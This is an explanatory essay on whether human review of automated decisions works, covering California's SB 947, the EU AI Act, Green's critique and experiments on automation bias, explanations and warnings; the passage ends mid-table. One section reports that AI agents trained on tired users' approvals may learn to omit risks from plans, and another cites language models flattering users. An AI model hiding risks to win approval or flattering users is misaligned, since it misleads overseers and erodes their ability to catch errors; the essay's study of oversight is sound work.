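California's SB 947 requires a human to check some automated employment decisions. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the law as the first of its kind in the United States. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate the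 decision, and the employee must receive a written notice that explains this.

The weak point is that the reviewer may corroborate the recommendation with the same data that produced it, without consulting other evidence such as witness interviews or personnel files. Suppose a system recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for scanning too few parcels, but the worker's scanner kept failing. A reviewer who looks only at the scanning data will find that it supports the recommendation. A conversation with the worker's supervisor might have revealed the faulty scanner.

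An earlier version of the bill would have prevented this more reliably because it required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation," according to a California Legislature analysis. Lawmakers also removed workers' right to sue, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* show. That leaves the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors to enforce the law, with a penalty of $500 per violation. But the final law sensibly puts the burden of proof on the employer. Once someone shows that an employer used a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

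### A test of meaningful involvement

These laws and the EDPS paper suggest that a reviewer's involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority to refuse, is competent, can access the relevant information, has enough time, and faces no penalty for disagreeing. The AI Act and SB 947 are much clearer about the first three conditions than about the last two.

| Condition | AI Act | SB 947 |
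|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | Overseers must be able to override or disregard the output | The employer can't use output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading |
| Competence | Overseers need competence and training | No requirement |
| Relevant information | Overseers must be able to understand the system and interpret its output | The reviewer must use the system's data or other relevant evidence |
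| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Not mentioned | No specific protection for reviewers |

The "necessary support" in the AI Act arguably includes time, but an organisation under pressure to cut costs will probably say it doesn't. The Act's rules on information in Articles 14 and 26 mostly concern the system, so an official may understand how a risk score works and still know nothing about the claimant except the score.

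EDPS starts from a slightly different list by Sterz and colleagues (2024), which includes "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer tries to prevent harm. These intentions matter but are hard for an outsider to check. It is much easier to find out whether a manager sets quotas or punishes disagreement, and EDPS acknowledges that such pressures shape what reviewers intend.

A reviewer needs all five conditions, because lacking one can make the others useless. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. The EDPS reports that advisers had the authority to change the result but had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

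Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax and welfare records to find supposed overpayments. Staff could in theory override the system and understood enough to do so, but the EDPS reports that many processed debt notices without proper review, partly because management's targets rewarded the number of notices issued.

How often reviewers disagree with a system doesn't by itself show whether they have authority over its recommendations. Hennis suggests that reviewers should reach a different outcome often enough to prove that they can, but a perfect reviewer of a system that is right 95% of the time will agree with it 95% of the time. EDPS cites an audit that found the same rate of agreement among Spanish police officers using VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. To tell whether the officers were careful or careless, an auditor would have to look at which recommendations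 they rejected and whether they could have rejected more.

### Sixty benefit decisions an hour

Suppose an official at a benefits agency confirms a system's recommendations at a rate of one a minute. The official has ten years' experience, can open every claimant's file and can reject any recommendation. This seems to meet the conditions on competence, information and authority.

One minute is enough for some checks. The EDPS points out that confirming that a picture shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver broke the law. An official can also easily confirm in a minute that a claimant has reached pension age. But reading the medical evidence to judge whether a claimant is too ill to work might take ten minutes. If an official has an hour for 60 such files and reads five properly, about 11 seconds remain for each of the other 55. Most claimants get no real review,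 although the agency can truthfully report an average of one minute per case.

The lack of time also undermines the other conditions. The official has access to the medical evidence but can't read most of it, and ten years' experience is little use without that evidence. The target also penalizes disagreement. If it takes ten minutes to read the file and write down reasons for rejecting a recommendation, an official who does this once an hour will finish 51 cases that hour instead of 60. If a manager compares officials by the number of cases they finish, confirming is always the safer choice, even though nobody has prohibited disagreement.

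The official's involvement therefore isn't meaningful for most of these claims, and a court could well treat the decisions as solely automated under either the EU or the UK rules. The arrangement also serves none of the reasons for having a human decide. In 11 seconds the official might notice a blank form, but won't catch a subtle error, recognise unusual hardship or be able to explain the decision later. Claimants may be worse off than under open automation, because they have less reason to ask for a human review when their letter says an official decided the claim.

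Giving every claim ten minutes would take ten officials instead of one. If 12 of the 60 recommendations are refusals, two officials could decide those, and the system could approve the rest where the law allows it. People would then make the decisions where a mistake harms claimants most, but they would miss claims that the system approved for too little money.

The agency could save staff time by reviewing only a sample. One official could check six of the 60 claims thoroughly in an hour, and over time the agency would learn how often the system is wrong and for whom. The EDPS accepts sampling where volumes are high, but warns that it usually finds mistakes only after the decisions have taken effect. Sampling also does nothing directly for the other 54 claimants. If the system wrongly refused one of them, that person still needs an official with the time and authority to reopen the case.

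## The case that human review often fails as a safeguard

An official who confirms sixty benefit decisions an hour fails mainly for lack of time, and an agency could fix that by hiring more officials. But Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that even reviewers with time, training and authority usually can't do what the rules require of them.

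Green read 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers about government algorithms, and sorted them by the role they give to people.

| What the document requires | Number | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token human satisfies the rule, and most high-stakes government algorithms already have a human making the final decision |
| Human discretion | 14 | People often reject good advice and accept bad advice |
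| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Its usual ingredients don't improve decisions, or are very hard to achieve |

He argues that people can't reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes. In his view, rules that rely on them to do so make flawed systems look safe, which helps agencies adopt systems they should have rejected. He concludes that legislators should stop relying on the reviewer and make agencies prove, before they use a system, that it suits the decision and that any human review of it works.

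Much of Green's evidence for the first step comes from research on automation bias and on judges who override risk scores. He adds that London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Advice can also influence the decisions of reviewers who don't accept it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk scores led people, including judges, to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A judge could reject a score as too high and still give less weight to whether the defendant will lose a job while in jail.

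Not all the evidence supports Green. He mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. People can sometimes correct an algorithm's mistakes, but a legislator has no good reason to assume that they will.

### Two tests of human correction

Researchers at the European Commission and a Spanish university tested whether human reviewers stop discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). They first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. Then 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the person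 they chose had done more sums or repaid more money.

Some professionals decided alone, while others got advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both attributes and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed the two AIs' advice equally often.

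Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it.

Participants hardly followed either AI, however. Even when the AI graded one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. Yet this weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of gender bias, so reviewers can ignore most of a system's advice and still pass on its bias. For example, if a group without advice picks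 the woman in 52 of 100 pairs of one man and one woman, advice that switches five of those choices to the man reduces her total to 47.

Participants who followed the generic AI might have noticed its discrimination and accepted it because they earned money for picking good performers. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. An employer needs to give such reviewers different instructions, because teaching them to spot bias won't help.

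In another experiment, *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether people improve advice when they can adjust it. The 292 participants predicted how others had done on a maths test, with a recommendation from either an algorithm or another person. The two sources were equally accurate. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its answer, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it.

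Participants' adjustments to the algorithm's recommendations made the final predictions less accurate. According to *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' summary on Oxford Law Blogs, participants were less likely to adjust recommendations with large errors than those with small ones. They also tended to make smaller changes when they did adjust a bad recommendation, although a safeguard should correct large errors more often and by larger amounts.

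Dietvorst and colleagues found that letting people adjust a model's output raised accuracy, because it persuaded them to use the model instead of their own, worse guesses. In this study, the alternative was an equally good recommendation, so greater uptake couldn't improve accuracy and the adjustments only did harm. The participants, all students at a technical university in Zurich, also knew the people they assessed only from short profiles. Someone who looked strong on paper but did badly on the day would mislead both the algorithm and the reviewer, but a teacher who knew that person might have caught the error.

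### People with AI against the better of the two alone

Two experiments can't show how review usually performs. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people using AI with people working alone, and also with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, an update on generative AI that collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

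The table gives the average differences in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that people with AI did better.

| People with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helped people, but an organisation that cared only about the measured result would on average have done better to use either the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. In the 2024 analysis, the combination scored 0.27 lower than the stronger of the two on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options. It scored 0.19 higher on tasks such as writing text or making images, but this figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

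Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. When people were better alone, people and AI working together outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better alone, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used equally accurate AI and the same kind of participants on different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
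|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, oversight rules have a problem, because review would improve accuracy most where staff already outperform the system. Agencies often buy a system expecting it to outperform their staff.

Some philosophers conclude that people should bind themselves to accept the AI's advice. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people mistake hard cases for easy ones, and so follow advice least when they would benefit from it most. The fact-checkers who overrated their own evidence fit this description. But a promise to defer would also have prevented the improvement on the bird task, where people raised the AI's accuracy from 73% to 90%. Such a promise makes sense only for someone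 with good evidence that the system is better at the task.

The loss seemed to be fading for a while. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 results don't continue that trend, but both estimates are too uncertain to show that the loss has grown. Only 171 of the 1,955 new results, or about 9%, include a score for the AI alone. The rest show whether AI helps people, but not whether people improve on the AI, as a safeguard against its errors must. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

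Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reply in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that these experiments gave people little chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis included conditions in which participants found out whether their answers were right. When participants got both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the human and AI together outperformed the better of the two working alone by an estimated 0.30. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31.

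The gain of 0.30 is uncertain, and no experiment in the analysis randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain it. The lack of feedback is also realistic, since a benefits official, for example, rarely learns whether a refused claimant was too ill to work. These experiments may underestimate what people could learn under good conditions, while giving a fair picture of many reviewing jobs.

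### False security and misplaced blame

Green next argues that oversight rules protect bad systems from criticism. He discusses State v. Loomis, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular because scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and courts have no reason to use scores that are not allowed to change any.

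This objection is strong against the reason the court gave, but weaker against the general idea that a score can inform a decision without settling it, as a probation officer's report does. Green would answer that people can't limit a score to that role, so his second step depends heavily on the first.

Some evidence suggests that a human presence reassures people whether or not it helps them. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by three oversight researchers, reports that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human takes part. Patients may assume that a doctor who approves an AI's diagnosis can explain or change it, even if the doctor can do neither. Green shows that agencies cite human review when critics object. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise while calling it a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review. But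 Green doesn't measure whether oversight rules cause agencies to adopt worse systems.

When such a system fails, the reviewer is easy to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline.

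Even excellent reviewers would struggle with such a system. Out of 100 matches, 96 are wrong and 4 are right. Suppose officers catch 90% of the wrong matches and never reject a right one:

- **Wrong matches that get through:** 96 × 0.1 = 9.6
- **Right matches that get through:** 4

About 70% of the matches that reviewers approve would still be wrong. Green thinks the police leadership, which chose to use the system, should be accountable for the result.

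Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. News reports blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

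Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that they had much less control than the blame implied. She chose famous accidents that illustrate the pattern, so they can't show how common it is. They still show that before an organisation names someone as the responsible human, it should ask what that person could have seen and what they could have done about it in time.

### Formal and real authority

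The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled this mismatch in 1997 as a gap between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (control in practice). A director may have the right to reject any contract. But if only the staff know which suppliers are reliable, the director will usually do best to sign what they propose, so the staff in effect choose the suppliers.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign every decision. The research funder's panel has formal authority over all 100 applications, but if it reads only the 15 closest to the cut-off, it has real authority over at most those 15. The benefits official who reads five files an hour properly and confirms 55 others has real authority over five. Reading isn't always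 enough to give reviewers real authority. The analysts in the farming cooperative study worked closely with the data and could choose any method, but a coin flip largely determined what they chose.

Economists have shown that delegating real authority works well when the agent's preferences are close enough to the delegator's. The funder loses little by letting software check that budgets add up, because everybody wants the same answer. The funder risks more by letting it judge merit, because the system may have learned to reproduce past panels' preferences.

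*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains that excessive control can also do harm in Aghion and Tirole's model, because staff who expect a well-informed boss to overrule them have less reason to gather information. Software has no motivation to lose, but the caseworkers who gather information for it might become less motivated.

An organisation that wants its people to keep real authority has to give them more than a veto. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds the ability to request further checks as a condition for meaningful involvement. Without that ability, reviewers who can only accept or reject the system's answer must either rely on it or guess.

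### Reviewers who get out of practice

Even a reviewer who starts with real authority may lose it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as a system does more, so they are least prepared when it fails. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this now applies to people who supervise AI agents, and that overseeing the agents makes people worse at oversight.

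Supervising an agent is harder than checking a single risk score. An agent plans a task, uses software tools and changes files faster than anyone can read its records. The supervisor has to approve a stream of requests while doing their own work, and after enough requests tends to stop reading them. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

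Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that arises because developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. Suppose tired users approve an agent's plan 80% of the time when it lists three risks and 95% of the time when it leaves them out. Training that rewards approval will make plans that omit risks more common, and users will then find it even harder to notice a problem. Mitchell and colleagues also use this loop to answer people who expect better training to make oversight unnecessary, since that training may depend on the same tired reviewers.

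The loop is plausible, but their paper is a position paper and doesn't measure how often the loop occurs. The evidence for lasting skill loss is also weaker than the evidence for inattention. It includes programmers' own accounts and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that people catch fewer errors after a year of approving an agent's work. Wang and Baiocchi's design could test this, because it compares people who lose access to a system with people who never had one.

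Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. A programmer might learn which mistakes one version makes, only for the next version to make different ones.

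### The people around the system

Most of this research concerns one person and one machine. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among people. On this view, doctors and judges keep developing their expertise with colleagues, the developers of the systems they use, and the people whose cases they decide.

AI can weaken these relationships. A doctor who gets a confident answer from a chatbot may not bother to ask a colleague, who might have disagreed. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did. She worries that professionals who get used to this will tolerate less criticism from one another, and so become worse at noticing a system's mistakes. Contact with developers also matters, because a doctor may notice that a tool keeps failing on one group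 of patients, but only the developers can repair it.

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) adds that research on oversight concentrates on the professional and neglects the person affected, who should also be able to understand, question and reshape the decision. That person often knows things the file doesn't show, such as that an employer reported the wrong income.

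Banks's account is a theory, and she doesn't test whether teams that talk more catch more errors. Talking can also do harm, as when colleagues share a prejudice or an official favours claimants who argue well. If she is right, though, an agency that trains and measures each reviewer separately could miss the main reason review fails.

### Whether to repair review or make agencies justify it

The obvious reply to Green is that the failure of human review is a reason to improve it. The In-Mind article agrees that simply having a human present achieves little. It recommends that organisations decide what review is for in each setting, then design the system, the training and the working conditions for that purpose.

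Green accepts that better design can help but doubts that it will be enough, for three reasons. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. Even perfect reviewers would not justify a system that is wrong in principle, such as facial recognition used to watch a whole population, and they would make it more accurate and therefore harder to oppose. The second reason applies least widely. It holds for forecasts of how a defendant will behave, but an official can check a sum or a claimant's date of birth much more easily than process the whole claim.

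Green doesn't want to remove people from decisions. He proposes banning some uses of algorithms outright. For the rest, the arrangement would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in open, rigorous tests.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm less trustworthy** | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows it helps | People alone |
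| **Algorithm more trustworthy** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows it helps |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to plan how to monitor the combination and test it before adopting it, ideally with members of the public first and then with the staff who will do the job. The agency would then publish its case, which the public or an elected body would have to approve. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

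The main drawback of this proposal is delay. In the welfare example from the previous section, officials decided 895 of 1,000 claims correctly and the system 951, so each month the agency spends on tests and hearings leads to more wrong decisions. The proposal also doesn't require anyone to prove that the existing officials decide well. Elected councils can also approve systems that most voters like but that harm a minority. Green's burden of proof is therefore easiest to defend where a wrong decision is hard to reverse, as with an arrest, and hardest where officials perform badly and claimants can easily appeal.

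Green's test is also the wrong one for some purposes, because it measures whether human involvement improves outcomes, by which he mainly means accuracy and fairness. Claimants also need a person who is accountable to them, however accurate the system is. The evidence that people rarely outperform a good system doesn't weaken the case for that accountability.

An agency that defends its reviewers on the ground that they provide accountability should have to show that they do, by reporting how many people asked for a hearing, how long they waited, whether the official could explain the decision, and how often the official changed it.

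## Which arrangements help reviewers catch bad advice

An organisation can try to improve human review by having the system explain its advice, requiring reviewers to decide before they see the advice, warning them about errors, or adding more reviewers. A good arrangement helps reviewers reject wrong advice without making them reject right advice, but many studies measure only one of these effects.

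Both halves matter because reviewers can also catch more errors by becoming more suspicious of all recommendations. The eligibility reviewer in the earlier example rejected 6 of 20 wrong recommendations and 10 of 80 right ones, making 76 correct decisions out of 100. If a stern memo leads that reviewer to reject 10 wrong recommendations and 18 right ones, the reviewer catches more errors but makes only 72 correct decisions.

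### Explanations

Explaining a system's reasons to reviewers does not necessarily help them notice when its advice is bad, though many people expect it to. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Their participants judged whether product reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement and made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

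Language models can now write a fluent case for almost any recommendation. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects people who screen applications. They worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, and had 72 experts and 156 community screeners decide which of 48 entries to a 2024 health equity competition should advance. The researchers randomly varied whether screeners had no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or the same recommendation with a written rationale.

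On criteria that called for personal judgement, screeners followed the AI's recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference on criteria with a factual answer. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way.

The researchers judged the screeners' decisions against the verdicts of four experts. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the same experiment, reports that screeners with either kind of advice did better than those without AI, but that the rationale did not improve quality further. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version of that paper, in which the recommendation improved decisions only when it came without a rationale. Screeners who read rationales rejected more entries by mistake and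 were less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong.

Screeners who saw the AI's rationale also let fewer weak entries through, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. The rationale therefore seems to have made them stricter without making them better at telling promising entries from weak ones. Okoone reports that screeners agreed with the AI about 75% of the time when they saw its recommendation and 54% when they didn't, so the advice accounts for only about 21 points of the agreement.

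A "wrong" rejection in this experiment is one that four experts disagreed with, and nobody knows whether the rejected projects would have succeeded. Still, the rationale influenced screeners most on personal judgements, where they had the least to check it against. The research funder's system also gives a short reason for each score, so it might influence the funder's panel in the same way.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) can test both halves of the question because the correct diagnosis was known for every image. The study showed 623 members of the public 12 photographs each and asked whether the mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten of the images and wrong about two. Everyone saw its answer and how confident it was. Some people also saw a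 heat map of the areas that had most affected the answer, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation by a language model. The table shows how much the AI changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Answer and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Answer and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
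| Answer and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

People with written explanations followed the AI most, in both directions. Overall they gained 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for people who saw only the answer, because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare answer, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right a share p of the time, the explanation therefore raises average accuracy when:

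4.8 × p > 6.5 × (1 − p), or p > 58%

This assumes that people would respond in the same way to a less accurate AI. The gain comes from people following a good system's advice more often, so a company that looked only at average accuracy would wrongly conclude that its explanations work. The people who got help were still right about only 76% of the images, compared with 83% for the AI alone, so if the aim is to have the AI's advice followed, letting it decide would achieve that more fully.

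Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's answer alone raised this by about 26 points and the written explanation by about 18, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong advice hardly lowered the physicians' accuracy, and the researchers conclude that expertise protected them. But the physicians were so rarely right without AI that wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much, whether or not expertise protected them.

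The researchers also found that 320 medical students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did on the same task. That is better evidence that expertise helps, although the measure of deference also counts people who couldn't diagnose the images that the AI got wrong. Written explanations did help physicians in one way, because their confidence matched their accuracy much better than it did without AI. A clinic could use that confidence to decide which cases need a second opinion, even if the explanations don't improve the diagnoses.

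### When explanations might work

An explanation is more likely to help if it makes the answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that many explanations fail because reading them takes about as much effort as solving the problem, and they found that people over-relied less when the explanation made a hard problem quick to check. For example, a benefits official can quickly check whether a claimant's March payslip is over the income limit, but can't easily check whether the claimant's overall profile suggests low need.

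Explanations can also have opposite effects on the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help. When explanations made the system seem more transparent, people were less likely to give up a right answer for a wrong recommendation. But transparency went with more trust in the system's competence and a feeling that the system was responsible for the result, and both made people more likely to give up right answers. The researchers varied only whether people saw explanations, not how much they trusted the system, so this account of the causes is less certain than a direct comparison would be.

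Better explanations won't help reviewers who have a financial reason to ignore them. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants reviewed requests for $10,000 loans. They could find out why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender affected the rating. Many chose not to look, especially when their bonus depended on whether the borrower repaid.

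Reviewers may catch more bad advice when an AI estimates its chance of being right than when it explains its answers. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), people in an experiment by Ruth Cohen and colleagues caught 37.5% of an AI's errors when it gave only that estimate, and 16.2% when it gave explanations. However, the differences among the four kinds of support in the study were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). In August 2026 the researchers replaced a title about a "persuasion paradox" with a more cautious one, and now conclude that no kind of support works best for every task.

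### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before they accepted an AI's advice. The 199 participants chose ingredient substitutes to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, some had to wait for the AI's answer, and some had to click to request it. Together, these three groups accepted wrong advice less often than participants who saw the AI's answer and explanation immediately.

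People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs were also more helpful to participants who enjoy thinking hard, so the reviewers who most need help may benefit least. An agency that lets its staff customise their screens shouldn't expect them to keep these designs switched on.

Deciding first may also lead people to stick to their own wrong answer when the advice is right. Xu and colleagues compared the two orders in their skin study. When the AI's answer came first, people did worse on the images it got wrong. Among physicians with written explanations, the share who got none of those images right was 19 percentage points higher. But final accuracy across all images was about the same in both orders. Most of the AI's answers were right, so any benefit from catching its errors was either too small to affect overall accuracy or offset by rejections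 of good advice.

Having reviewers decide before they see the advice therefore does more to protect independent judgement than to raise accuracy. It also gives the organisation a record of what they thought beforehand. But it requires a full review of every case. The official who confirms sixty claims an hour can't form an opinion on each one first, so the agency would have to reserve this method for refusals or a random sample.

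A bigger change is to remove the recommendation. A hypothesis-driven display helps people explore the evidence for different answers but doesn't choose one. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared this with recommendation-driven displays, which give people an answer. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme, such as a type of animal, was present. The AI was right 70% of the time.

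Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. It starts with two rates. The hit rate (H) is how often people say yes when the theme is present, and the false alarm rate (F) is how often they say yes when it isn't. The function Z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5 and 31% becomes about −0.5. Two measures follow:

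sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well people tell the cases apart, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before they say yes. Someone with a hit rate of 69% and a false alarm rate of 31% has a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 0.

Recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 on their own and by 0.34 with an explanation. For the person in the example, a drop of 0.34 with no change in sensitivity would raise the hit rate from 69% to 80% and the false alarm rate from 31% to 44%. The hypothesis-driven display did not significantly change the criterion, so people needed about as much evidence as without AI.

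However, none of the displays significantly changed sensitivity or overall accuracy, even though people took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle with the hypothesis-driven display, compared with 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation. Participants without AI were very reluctant to say yes, so lowering their criterion could help where missing something is worse than a false alarm. It would do harm in a fraud investigation, where a false alarm means accusing an innocent person. An organisation that tracks only accuracy wouldn't notice the shift in either case.

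### Warnings

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers that the system makes mistakes. The EU's AI Act partly relies on this by requiring that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments about an imaginary disease. Participants diagnosed each patient by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a tissue sample. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Participants then diagnosed 25 samples without the AI, which showed whether they had learned to repeat its mistake.

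In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, with 175 students, some participants learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some learned that 80% were right, and the rest got no figure. By the later part of the assisted stage, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors on the samples the AI misjudged than the group without a figure. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy, but the two groups that got a figure did not differ significantly from each other. Once the AI was gone, there were no significant differences among the three groups.

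Participants who got no figure later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true rate of 17%. They had still followed its mistakes, and knowing an error rate doesn't show which recommendations to reject.

The second experiment, with 198 people, used a general message that AI can make errors and be biased. People who read it were less likely to adopt the AI's mistake. The third, with 243 people, added a group that never had AI advice. The message again helped somewhat, but people who read it and used the AI still made more errors than those who worked without AI.

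The main measure in these experiments covers only the samples that the AI got wrong, so it can't show whether warned participants also rejected more correct advice. A more specific warning would probably help people reject wrong advice and accept correct advice. If participants had known that the AI failed on samples with slightly more light cells, they could have checked those carefully and accepted the rest. An agency can give such a warning only if its testing has shown where the system fails.

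### More reviewers

If one reviewer misses errors, an organisation can add others and let the majority decide. Suppose five reviewers are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The 10 and the 5 count the possible sets of three and four correct reviewers. The majority of the five is therefore right 84% of the time, more often than any one reviewer alone. But if all five copy one system that is right 70% of the time, the majority will also be right 70% of the time, because the reviewers will all be right or wrong together.

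Reviewers who copy the system only some of the time do more damage than one might expect. The table also includes a panel whose members each copy the system in a random half of the cases and use their own judgement in the rest.

| How the five members vote | Wrong advice overturned | Right advice kept | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
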